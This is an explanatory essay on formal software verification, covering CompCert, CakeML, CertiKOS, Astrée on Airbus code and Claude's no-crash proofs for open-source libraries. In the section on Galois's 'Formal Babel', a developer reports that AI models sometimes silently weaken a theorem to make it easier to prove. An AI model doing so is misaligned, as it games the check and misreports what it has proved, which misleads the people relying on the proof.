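CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. Six produced wrong code, all in the unproved part that reads C source and simplifies it. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the answer should be 1, but the compiled program returned 0 because it did not treat the comparison as signed. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction that reserves memory has a 16-bit field for the amount, and the model omitted this limit, so CompCert could generate instructions that do not exist. The assembler rejected them, so no faulty program resulted.

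The researchers found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, although such errors were common in every other compiler they tested. After the developers fixed the reported bugs and extended the proof to more of the front end, about six processor-years of testing found no case of CompCert generating wrong code. This is strong evidence that the proof works, but Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers. CompCert also performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so there are fewer places for errors to occur.

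### When two proofs join

CompCert's passes fit together because the output language of each pass is exactly the input language of the next, with the same semantics. Proofs from separate projects rarely match so well. A C programmer might try to prevent overflow like this:

`if (x + 1 > x) x = x + 1;`

Suppose a program adds 1 to x only if `(x+1)>x`. One team proves that x never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above, using a model in which 32-bit arithmetic wraps around. In that model, when x is 2,147,483,647, x + 1 wraps to −2,147,483,648, so the test fails and x stays the same. Another team verifies a compiler against the C standard, which leaves signed overflow undefined. Their compiler may assume that overflow never happens, treat the test as always true and delete it. The compiled program then adds 1 to 2,147,483,647, and x becomes negative. Yang and colleagues saw GCC, LLVM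 and Intel's compiler evaluate `(x+1)>x` as true in this way.

Both theorems are true, but the compiler theorem covers only programs that cannot go wrong under the C standard, and this program can. The two proofs can be joined only if every program that is safe in the first team's semantics is also safe in the second's and behaves the same way, which is not the case. The first proof can, however, be joined to CompCert's, because Leroy's semantics defines the result of an overflow.

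Models of memory can differ too. CompCert's model divides memory into separate blocks, and a pointer cannot move from one block to another. A kernel that treats memory as a single row of bytes would need an additional theorem relating the two models.

Even when two models agree, they may be written in different proof assistants. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) describes a system that reports evidence about the state of a computer. Its developers wrote their proofs in Rocq, but planned to implement the software in a language defined in HOL4 and run it on seL4, whose proofs are in Isabelle. To connect their proofs to that language, they had to define its semantics again in Rocq. No proof assistant can check this copy against the original unless someone connects Rocq and HOL4.

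### CakeML: one theorem from program to processor

The language in that example was CakeML, a version of the functional language ML with a verified compiler. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, explains that the compiler can run inside the HOL4 proof assistant. This produces a theorem about a specific list of machine-code bytes, with no reference to the compiler. The developers also compiled the compiler itself this way, so they did not have to trust another compiler to build it. CompCert, in contrast, depends on the OCaml compiler and on an unverified tool that turns Rocq definitions into OCaml.

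Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, extended the chain of proofs to hardware. They designed a simple processor called Silver, proved that its circuit description implements its instruction set, and joined this proof to the compiler's. For a word-counting program, this gives a single theorem: if the program and its input are in memory at the start, the circuit eventually halts, and its output is the correct count unless it ran out of memory.

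Joining the proofs revealed a mistake in CakeML's main theorem. One of its assumptions, about how pointers are aligned in memory, was inconsistent, so no machine could satisfy it and the theorem was vacuous. Nobody noticed until the team tried to prove the assumption for an actual processor, but the fix was easy. The first programs also failed on Silver because the memory layout was slightly wrong. The theorem permitted this failure because it allowed a program to stop early for lack of memory, and a failed start-up check was treated as that case.

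Of the projects in this section, CakeML has the most complete chain of proofs, but the system at the bottom is tiny. The Silver processor has no operating system and takes about four hours to compile a one-line program that an ordinary Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds. The team still has to trust the software that turns the circuit description into a configuration for a programmable chip, the chip itself, and a script that loads the memory.

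Other projects have reused parts of CakeML. Pancake is a language for low-level code such as device drivers. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) explains that Pancake's compiler translates programs into one of CakeML's intermediate languages, then uses CakeML's passes and their proofs. It can reuse them because Pancake's developers adopted CakeML's semantics instead of writing their own.

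### CertiKOS: a multicore kernel in layers

CertiKOS, a framework from a group led by Zhong Shao at Yale, applies the same idea to operating systems. The group used it to verify mC2, a kernel with 6,500 lines of C and assembly that runs on several cores at once. seL4's proofs still do not cover multicore execution. *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019) reports that the work on concurrency took about two person-years, on top of two for an earlier single-core version.

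The kernel consists of layers. Each module comes with a proof that, when it runs on the interface below, it behaves as the interface above describes. Strict rules govern how modules combine:

- Two modules can stand side by side if they use the same lower interface and the same relation between low-level and high-level states.
- One module can stand on another if it uses exactly the interface that the other provides.
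- Code on different cores can run together if each core's guarantees meet the others' assumptions. For example, a core that waits for a lock assumes that the others will release it within a limited number of steps.

A thread-safe version of CompCert ensures that the proofs about the C code also hold for the compiled assembly code. The work also revealed a bug that every test had missed. A lock gave each waiting core a numbered ticket and used "less than" to compare it with the number being served. After about four billion tickets, the numbers wrap around to zero, and a core could then have taken the lock while another core still held it.

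The chain of proofs has gaps at the lowest level. The proofs assume that all cores see changes to memory in a single order, but x86 processors can delay when other cores see some changes. Gu and colleagues believed that their proofs would still hold because of how the kernel uses locks, but they had not proved it. The start-up code and some drivers, including the disk driver, had no proofs, and the kernel had no verified storage system.

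### Everest and HACL*

Project Everest, a collaboration that included Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria, aimed to verify the software behind HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Its cryptographic library is HACL*. The American formal-methods company Galois cites HACL* in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* as evidence that fast cryptographic code can be both verified and practical. But according to Huang and colleagues' profile of HACL*, the tool that translates it to C is unverified, so the chain of proofs has a gap.

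### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) investigated what goes wrong where verified code meets the unverified parts around it. They studied IronFleet (34,000 lines, including proofs), Verdi (54,000) and Chapar (20,000), three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code and specifications, looked for bugs already known from similar systems, and ran the servers with a test tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made operating-system calls fail.

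They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved state before safely storing the new one, so a crash could lose data |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar test program was true whatever the servers did |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program was correct |

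Many of the bugs came from false assumptions. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. An old update could therefore arrive again and overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code crashed when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because it ran out of memory for nested function calls, a limit the proof did not model.

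IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, although the code ensured this. The researchers changed seven lines to remove that protection, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they knew about the omission and did not count it as a bug.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Even so, as with CompCert, verification nearly eliminated errors in the parts it covered, and the remaining errors were at the edges of those parts. IronFleet, which had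 the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

The bugs were in a few hundred lines of interface code and specifications, a tiny part of everything assumed correct in the proofs, so looking for them takes little effort. The researchers' automated tests could detect 13 of the 16. But a system assembled from hundreds of verified components would have many more interfaces, each with assumptions that someone must either prove or test.

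### Galois on "Formal Babel"

Galois argued in 2026 that incompatible semantics are now the main obstacle. AI has made proofs plentiful, but they work together only within carefully built families of tools. By its account there are dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C, of memory and of concurrency. It calls this "Formal Babel" and proposes three remedies:

- Every major language should have one extensible formal semantics that covers the features production software uses, with connections down to the hardware.
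- Every compiler should come with a machine-checked proof and match the speed of today's production compilers. Verified translators should also convert old code from one language to another.
- Verification tools should share foundations, so that developers merge and adapt existing tools instead of starting new ones.

Galois is right that proofs now take much less work. CertiRocq, formerly CertiCoq, is a compiler from Rocq's own language to C, and could replace the unverified translation that CompCert relies on. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a CertiRocq developer describes how an AI agent proved one of the compiler's passes correct in about four days, in 7,800 lines. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. Progress on combining the proofs of separate parts has been slower. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (December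 2025) noted that CertiCoq's components had proofs but that work on a theorem for the whole compiler was still under way.

Joining proofs is also proof work, so AI should make it easier too, and a single semantics for each language may be less necessary than Galois suggests. Leroy proposed proving connections between independently developed semantics, which would also help find mistakes in each. But the CertiRocq developer warns that AI models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. This is especially harmful at an interface, where the exact statement determines whether two proofs fit together.

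Agreeing on a common semantics, which is partly a task for standards bodies, would solve only some of these problems. It would remove the disagreement over overflow in the example above, but it would not have revealed to Chapar's developers that their network could duplicate messages, because their model was already clear and the network did not match it.

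## Airbus flight-control software checked for one class of error

In November 2003, six years before the seL4 proof, an analyser named Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 could never divide by zero, overflow a number or read outside an array. The software had 132,000 lines of C, about 15 times as many as seL4, and the analysis took 80 minutes on a PC, according to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Researchers there had started writing Astrée two years earlier to meet a need at Airbus.

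These faults are called run-time errors. They can be catastrophic, and the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) attributes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket to one of them, an arithmetic overflow. Run-time errors suit automatic verification because the C standard and the details of the machine already define them, so nobody at Airbus had to write a specification.

### Covering every run of a loop

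A flight-control program is essentially one long loop. Every 10 milliseconds it reads the sensors, computes new values and sends commands to the control surfaces. A ten-hour flight repeats the loop 3.6 million times, and each pass depends on values left over from earlier ones. Astrée covers all these passes by abstract interpretation. Its simplest description of a variable is an interval from the lowest to the highest value the variable might have.

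Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues (2015), in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, demonstrate the method on a tiny loop:

`x = 1; while (x < 100) { x = x + 2; }`

Let X be an interval containing every value that x can have when a round begins. It must contain the starting value, 1. If it contains some value, it must also contain that value plus 2, unless the sum is 100 or more, in which case the loop stops. So X should satisfy

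X = [1, 1] ∪ ((X + 2) ∩ (−∞, 99]),

where ∪ gives the smallest interval that covers both parts and ∩ gives their overlap. A solution is a fixed point, meaning that the right-hand side turns X back into X. One more round then adds nothing new, so by induction X covers any number of rounds.

The analyser could start from [1, 1] and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, which gives [1, 3], then [1, 5], and finally [1, 99] after 49 steps. This is slow for long loops and never finishes for some endless ones. Widening avoids this by replacing any bound that is still changing with infinity. Here the upper bound rises from 1 to 3, so widening gives [1, ∞). Applying the right-hand side to [1, ∞) gives [1, 99], which lies inside it, so [1, ∞) is safe. A second operation, narrowing, then replaces the infinite bound with 99. Since x is at most 99 when a round begins, the addition gives at most 101 and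 cannot overflow.

Narrowing does not always repair the guess. Suppose x starts at zero and each round computes x = 0.9x + 35. The value approaches 350 but never passes it, yet once the analyser has guessed infinity, the formula gives infinity again. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, solved this by widening in stages through a list of thresholds. If the list contains 100 and 1,000, the analyser tries 100 first. That fails because 0.9 × 100 + 35 is 125, which is above 100. It then tries 1,000, which works because 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 is 935, which is below 1,000. This bound is nearly three times the true limit, but it still rules out an overflow by a wide margin.

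### A false alarm and how to remove it

Intervals describe each variable separately, so they lose any connection between variables. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, show what this costs with a rate limiter, a piece of code that makes an output follow an input without changing too quickly. The input X lies between −128 and 128. The largest permitted change, D, lies between 0 and 16, and S is the previous output. If the input is too far above the previous output, the program moves the new output Y up by D:

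`if (D <= X - S) Y = S + D;`

The test ensures that S + D is at most X, so Y cannot exceed 128. Interval analysis misses this and shows only that if the previous output was at most M, the new one is at most M + 16. Because this bound grows by 16 at each step, no finite bound holds for every step. The analyser therefore widens the bound to infinity and warns of an overflow that cannot happen.

Astrée removes this false alarm with a richer description, the octagon, which records limits on the sum or difference of two variables. The program stores X − S in a variable R, so R + S equals X and lies between −128 and 128. Whenever the line above changes Y, R is at least D and therefore not negative. So S is at most 128, and Y is at most 128 + 16 = 144. A fixed point therefore exists, and Astrée's thresholds lead it to a bound of 261, which is about twice the true maximum but tight enough to remove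 the warning.

Octagons fail in turn on digital filters, which control programs use to smooth signals. Suppose each round computes 1.5x − 0.7y + t, where x and y are the filter's last two outputs and the input t lies between −1 and 1. If both outputs are within ±M, intervals allow the next one to reach 2.2M + 1, which is always larger than M. Astrée's developers therefore added ellipses. For a filter ax − by + t, with t between −T and T, they proved that each round preserves the condition

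x² − axy + by² ≤ k

if 0 < b < 1, a² < 4b and k ≥ (T / (1 − √b))². In the example, k = 37.5 is enough, and it follows that the output stays within about ±13.8, ignoring rounding errors, which Astrée adds separately. An engineer who simply told the analyser the correct range would not help, because a range alone does not survive the next round. Even a weak property such as "this number never overflows" can need a sophisticated proof.

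### From hundreds of alarms to none

Someone has to investigate every alarm. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, clearing them by hand would take several person-years. They developed Astrée on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false and improve the analyser until few remained.

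In *Astrée*, Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe the same process from the user's side. Their first analysis of a control program with 200,000 lines produced 467 alarms. Many came from one small routine whose output range, as Astrée computed it, was 200 times wider than its input range. When the program fed the result into a second copy of the routine, the range grew to the largest numbers the machine can hold. Astrée's developers found that it was widening too often and added an option to widen half as often, which reduced the alarms to 327.

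Most of the remaining alarms came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Neighbours always differ by more than 1, but Astrée analysed all positions in the table together, so its range for the difference included zero. The engineers added an instruction for Astrée to analyse each position separately, which left 11 alarms.

At least one of the 11 alarms pointed to a real error. The program checked that two hardware registers each held at least 25, then divided by their sum. But it read the registers again for the division, and by then both could have changed to zero. A test would reveal this only if the registers changed between the check and the division. The engineers eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

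| Program | Lines of C | Analysis time | Alarms at first | Alarms later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control program | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min | 1,200 | 11, or 3 in some versions | Blanchet and colleagues |
| Control program | 200,000 | about 6 h | 467 | 0 | Delmas and Souyris |
| Control program | 400,000 | 11 h 48 min | not given | 0 | Cousot and colleagues |
| Control program | 808,800 | 50 h 13 min | not given | 1 | Bertrane and colleagues |
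| Avionics program with 15 parallel processes | 1.6 million | 30 h | 12,000 | about 1,100 | Bertrane and colleagues |

The last program is the largest and the only one for which Astrée was far from a proof. Analysing it required an extended version of Astrée that handles parallel processes. The program also sorts lists, formats text and handles network messages, and Bertrane and colleagues attribute most of the alarms to Astrée's lack of descriptions suited to such data, rather than to the parallelism.

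### Why restricted code made this possible

*Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) states that Astrée accepts many C programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. Airbus's control programs are unusually easy to analyse in several ways.

No function calls itself, directly or indirectly, so Astrée can analyse a function separately at each call, using the ranges that apply there. The programs never request memory while running, so the set of variables is fixed. Flight time is also limited, and a counter that rises at most once per round cannot pass 3.6 million in ten hours, which is far below the limit of a 32-bit integer.

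The similarity of the programs also matters. Engineers draw the control system as a diagram, and a generator turns it into C by combining blocks from a small library. The same difficulty therefore recurs throughout the code, and Blanchet and colleagues found that a single improvement typically removed dozens or even hundreds of false alarms.

The main loop connects nearly all of the 10,000 or more variables, so the developers could not analyse the program in separate pieces. The computing time for an octagon grows with the cube of the number of variables, which rules out a single octagon covering all of them. Astrée instead uses octagons for small groups of variables that appear together in the code. In one program it formed 2,600 groups of about four variables each, and only 400 of them improved the result.

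Astrée took a team of four or five people about seven years to develop, according to *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009). That is roughly 30 person-years, more than the original seL4 proof, but the analyser works on every program in the family, including new versions. Adapting it to another family takes more work. To analyse 14,000 lines of software for a European cargo spacecraft, the developers first had to add support for quaternions, groups of four numbers that represent orientation. Astrée then finished in under an hour with no false alarms.

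### Microsoft's drivers and Meta's Infer

Microsoft used model checking to verify a different narrow property. Its Static Driver Verifier, which grew out of the SLAM research project, checks whether a device driver running inside the Windows kernel follows the kernel's rules, such as never releasing a lock it does not hold.

The tool starts with a very coarse model of the driver. Suppose a driver acquires a lock if a variable b is true, does some work, and then releases the lock if b is true. A model that tracks only the lock contains a path on which the driver releases the lock without acquiring it, which breaks the rule. The tool then checks this path against the real code and finds it impossible, because b would have to be false at the first test and true at the second, and the driver doesn't change b in between. It adds b to the model and searches again. If it finds no violation, the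 driver obeys the rule, provided the tool's simplified models of Windows and of memory are adequate.

Refining a model one impossible path at a time works well when a rule depends on few facts about the data. Blanchet and colleagues considered it unsuitable for flight control, where almost every variable matters. The fixed point that Astrée found for one program's main loop included 9,600 intervals, more than 38,000 octagon constraints and 1,900 ellipses. It contained over 16,000 numerical constants, of which at most 550 appeared in the program's text. Step-by-step refinement would be unlikely to produce an ellipse, and might never finish.

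Meta's Infer checks larger programs, apps with millions of lines of code, for errors such as the use of null pointers and memory leaks. It analyses each procedure separately and stores a summary of what the procedure requires and does. When a programmer submits a change, Infer has to re-analyse only the code the change affects, so it can report problems while the programmer still remembers the code.

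Infer achieves this by giving up the guarantee. Its main engine for memory errors follows a limited number of paths through each procedure and can miss errors on the paths it drops. For an app that Meta updates constantly, finding many real bugs quickly is probably worth more than a proof with thousands of false alarms. For aircraft software, however, Miné and Delmas (2015), in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, accept that bug finders of this kind help with debugging but rule them out for verification, because a program may still fail even if the tool gives no warnings.

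### What the proof leaves out

Miné and Delmas report that Airbus engineers used Astrée on programs of up to 650,000 lines, but proved functional properties, which are stronger, only for small pieces of C. Functional properties take more effort because someone has to write down what each function should compute, whereas the definition of an overflow is the same in every program. Huang and colleagues describe the choice of method as partly a trade-off between this effort and how much one proves.

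Astrée checks only for run-time errors, so a program could pass its analysis without an alarm and still move the elevator up when it should go down. Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that freedom from run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". Airbus used other tools to check that each round finishes in time and that rounding errors stay small.

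The result also depends on Astrée itself, which has about 80,000 lines of OCaml and no machine-checked proof of correctness. In 2015 researchers were building analysers with such proofs, but these could not yet match Astrée's precision or speed. Astrée also examines C rather than machine code, which is partly why Airbus was testing CompCert.

Finally, engineers must supply the range of each sensor reading, and Astrée assumes these ranges are correct. It does not model how the aircraft responds to the program's commands, although that response determines the next readings. Proving that the controls keep an aircraft stable would require analysing the program together with a mathematical model of the aircraft. Bertrane and colleagues regard obtaining a sound model as a separate research problem.

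## Proofs written by Claude for 123 open-source libraries

Airbus's programs suited Astrée partly because they never request memory while running or use functions that call themselves. Ordinary open-source libraries often do both. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem published proofs of a similarly narrow property for 123 of these libraries. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) put the total at 180 million lines, about 140 times as many as in the AI-written proof of the xv6 kernel.

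Reading the proofs at one line per second, day and night, would take nearly six years, but nobody has to read them because Rocq checks every line. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that language models have removed the main obstacle to verifying most software, which was the years of expert work required. Jason Gross of Theorem told VentureBeat that one earlier project had taken 15 person-years, and that engineers with doctorates used to write the proofs that AI now writes.

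### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

All 123 libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library comes with one or more short test programs. A typical test program takes a block of bytes, passes it to the library as if it were a file or a message, and exits. The fuzzer then changes the bytes and runs the program again.

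Such a test is already most of a specification. It determines which code runs and where the input comes from, and everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. To get a theorem, one replaces "the inputs tried so far" with "every input". For a compiled test program P, the theorem is:

For every input of less than 64 MiB, P exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

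A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory that the program may use at that point. An assertion is a check that stops the program if something the programmers rely on is false. Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 test programs, or "entry points", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, explains that the project automatically converted the existing tests into specifications. So, as with Astrée, nobody had to work out separately what each library should do.

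A proof covers every possible input below the limit, and the number of those inputs has more than 150 million digits. Testing can try only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a library fails only if eight particular bytes have one particular value. A fuzzer that guessed those bytes at random, a million times a second, would need more than 500,000 years to try every value. Real fuzzers do better because they keep and modify inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they can still miss such a fault, whereas a proof cannot because it has to cover that value too.

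The size limit does leave some faults outside the theorem. Bloch's binary search fails only on lists of about a billion entries or more. If a program reads its list from the input and each entry takes at least one byte, an input below 64 MiB holds at most 67 million entries, so the sum of two positions never overflows and the theorem would be true even if the program contained Bloch's bug. A program that expands its input, such as a decompressor, could still build a list long enough to fail, and the proof would then have to cover that case.

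### Modelling the processor and Linux

The theorems are about RISC-V machine code rather than C, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The gaps in the C standard don't matter either, because the processor's manual defines, for example, what happens when an addition overflows. The disadvantage is that the proofs must be written in terms of registers and addresses instead of the programmer's variables and arrays.

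A model of a processor describes its state, which consists of the contents of the registers and memory and the address of the next instruction, and gives a rule for how each instruction changes that state. For example, the RISC-V instruction `lbu a0, 0(a1)` loads one byte from the address in register a1 into register a0. If the program may read that address, a0 receives the byte and the processor moves on to the next instruction. Otherwise, the program crashes. Proving that the program never crashes requires showing that the crash case never arises for any instruction it executes.

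The program also depends on Linux, which supplies its memory and its input. The model therefore needs rules for system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel. When a program asks for more memory, Linux chooses where the new block goes, and the programmer cannot predict the choice, so the proof has to work for any location that the model allows. If the model leaves out something that Linux can do, such as refusing the request, the theorem does not cover that case.

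A program may execute billions of instructions on a large input, so the proof cannot cover them one by one. It uses invariants, as the seL4 proof did. For example, a loop that counts the commas in the input keeps an address p. It sets p to the address of the first byte, called start, and adds 1 until p reaches the address just after the last byte, called end. The invariant is start ≤ p ≤ end. The loop reads a byte only when p ≠ end, so p < end and the read is inside the input. Adding 1 to p then gives at most end, so the invariant still holds. The loop must stop because end − p falls by one each time and cannot go below zero. This argument takes a few lines for an input of any length.

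The theorem excludes memory-safety errors as well as crashes, which makes it more useful than one that rules out crashes alone, because many dangerous faults don't cause a crash. If a program writes one byte past the end of an array, the processor usually doesn't signal an error, because the next byte also belongs to the program. The write may still corrupt another variable, and attackers often exploit this.

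### From a failed proof to a patch

Suppose a library uses the first byte of the input, d, to look up a value in a table of 16 one-byte entries:

`if (d <= 16) x = table[d];`

The entries have positions 0 to 15, so the comparison should be `<`. At the load instruction, the proof has to show that the address T + d is at most T + 15, where T is the address of the first entry. The only available fact about d is that d ≤ 16, which is not enough.

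A proof attempt can get stuck like this because it needs a stronger invariant to capture why the program is safe, or because the theorem is false. The missing case here is d = 16, so the input to test is a single byte with the value 16. If the library reads outside the table on that input, the bug is real, and the fix is to change `<=` to `<` and recompile. The proof then has d < 16 and can finish. The theorem applies only to the recompiled program, and the old one remains unsafe.

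Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One of them, a buffer overflow in the widely used XML parser libexpat, is now listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Others were logic errors. Anthropic points out that some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years, although OSS-Fuzz is designed to find bugs like these. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem covers only the patched version, so users don't benefit until the maintainers accept and release the patch.

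Formalising software can expose bugs even if nobody finishes a proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how, in September 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of proposed changes that fixed bugs, including errors in the timing of parallel operations. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the result but warn that such a proof is about Claude's Lean version of the code, which may differ from the code itself. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the specification and the formal model.

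The proofs for the 123 libraries avoid one of these problems because they are about the compiled program itself. They still rely on models of RISC-V and Linux, but all 239 theorems share these models, so adding a library does not add to the work of checking them.

### Why 391 lines of C needed 630,000 lines of proof

One of the smallest examples is cJSON, a library that reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data. The example has 391 lines of C and about 630,000 lines of proof, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio for seL4 was 23 in 2009 and is now roughly 100. Taken at face value, these ratios would make Claude's proofs extremely inefficient, especially since they prove a much weaker property than seL4's proofs do.

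The comparison is misleading because the proof covers far more than those 391 lines. A C program depends on the C library, a set of standard routines for jobs such as allocating memory, copying text and converting digits to numbers. The project linked its test programs with musl, a small C library, so each compiled program contains every musl routine it needs, and its proof has to cover those routines too. The seL4 kernel runs without a C library.

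OpenNET reports a compiled program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions with about 600,000 lines of proof. If cJSON's compiled program is the same size, its 630,000 lines of proof average 35 per instruction. Even if each line of cJSON's source code became ten instructions, the library would account for only about 4,000 of the 18,000, and most of the rest would be musl and start-up code.

The 239 entry points average about 750,000 lines of proof each, not much more than cJSON. Since many of the other libraries are much larger than 391 lines, this suggests that the parts common to every program take up a large share of the 180 million lines. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much distinct code Claude verified. The total may also be high because an AI has no reason to keep proofs short. A model can write out a hundred similar cases where a person writing by hand would look for a general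 lemma to save work later.

Proving the C library correct is worth the effort, because bugs there are as dangerous as bugs anywhere else. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher fuzzed another piece of verified software, a Lean implementation of the zlib compression format. The fuzzer found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified support code that every compiled Lean program needs. A proof about the whole compiled program would have had to cover the runtime, and would have failed there.

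### Stronger proofs for zlib and a Python interpreter

A decompressor that always returned an empty file would never crash, so it would satisfy the no-crash theorem. Ruling out such a decompressor requires a specification of the correct output. For zlib, the published standard RFC 1950 provides one, and Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to it.

The standard's checksum, which detects damaged data, shows how code can differ from its specification. It uses two running sums, a and b, which start at 1 and 0. For each byte x of the data:

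a becomes (a + x) mod 65,521, and then b becomes (b + a) mod 65,521,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The checksum is 65,536·b + a. Division is slow, so fast implementations let both sums grow and take the remainders only once every 5,552 bytes. This gives the same answer as long as neither sum overflows in between. In the worst case both sums start at 65,520 and every byte is 255, so after n bytes

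b = 65,520·(n + 1) + 255·n·(n + 1)/2.

For n = 5,552 this is 4,294,690,200, just below the 32-bit limit of 4,294,967,295. For n = 5,553 it is 4,296,171,735, which is too large. A programmer who chose blocks of 5,553 bytes would be repeating the overflow mistake from Bentley's binary search, with a much smaller margin. Tests would probably never reveal it, because the overflow needs a long run of bytes that are nearly all 255, but a proof for 32-bit sums would fail at once.

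RFC 1950 is written in English, so somebody still has to translate it into logic. The translation is short, and people can compare it with the standard line by line.

Python has no such standard to translate. Its main implementation, CPython, serves as the reference, and programmers mostly learn what unusual Python code does by running it. For the project, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python. Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against contracts much as Dafny does for its own language, confirmed that the interpreter follows a formal semantics meant to match CPython's.

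To test that match, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed for 99.95% of them. OpenNET reports that the remaining differences, which would be roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases. Because the new interpreter provably follows the semantics, a disagreement with CPython normally means the semantics is wrong or deliberately different. The test therefore checks the specification against observed behavior. It is only as thorough as the program generator, and Csmith, which tested CompCert in a similar way, left out whole features of C.

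### What the 239 theorems do not cover

For the no-crash proofs, the main omissions are:

- **Functions that no test reaches.** There are about two entry points per library, and each theorem covers only what its test does. If a test always opens a file, reads it and closes it, the theorem does not cover an application that reads after closing.
- **Other processors.** The machine code is for RISC-V, while most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm.
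- **Dynamic linking.** Most Linux programs do not contain the C library but load a shared copy when they start. The theorem is about one fixed sequence of bytes, and a dynamically linked program runs whatever copy is installed.
- **Threads.** The test programs do one thing at a time. Two threads that use a library at once can interfere with each other, as two cores could in seL4.
- **Correct output.** Apart from special cases like zlib, a library may return a wrong answer as long as it does not crash.

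Faulty hardware is also outside the model, as it was for seL4.

Because of the second and third points, hardly anyone runs the exact programs that have proofs. The proofs may not hold for the same source code compiled for another processor. For example, a library might detect overflow with the test `(x+1)>x`, which some compilers delete. If the RISC-V compiler kept the test and the x86 compiler deleted it, Claude could prove the RISC-V program safe even though the x86 program could write outside an array. A proof that the C code has no undefined behaviour would avoid this problem, but it would depend on the compiler being correct.

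The patches do carry over, because they correct the source code that everyone compiles. They are probably the project's largest immediate benefit for most users. The proofs also make further memory errors in the tested parts of the libraries much less likely, because most such errors do not depend on the processor.

### Why x86 is harder

The obvious remedy is to prove theorems about the machine code that people run. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) does this for part of the messaging app Signal on Arm processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a first result for x86 on 30 October, eight days after Anthropic's. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 had started in mid-September, using leading AI models guided by experts. They wrote their formal model and proofs in Lean. Leip says theirs is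 the first published proof to cover a Linux process from start to finish for a 64-bit x86 program containing glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use.

The x86 instruction set is much larger and more complicated than RISC-V's, so the processor model needs many more rules. The larger difficulty may be glibc, which is built for speed. Before a C program's own code begins at `main`, glibc prepares memory, reads settings and chooses the fastest version of many routines for the processor. A plain C program typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before `main` with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V.

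One of the routines that glibc calls during start-up is `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text:

| Version of `strcmp` | Instructions | Jumps | Return points |
|---|---|---|---|
| musl, compiled for RISC-V | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| glibc, for the x86 processor that Zellic used | 316 | 45 | 12 |

The musl version compares one byte at a time. In C, a zero byte marks the end of a text. If all the bytes so far were equal and none was zero, neither text has ended, so the next byte of each is safe to read. This is the invariant, and the rest of the proof is short.

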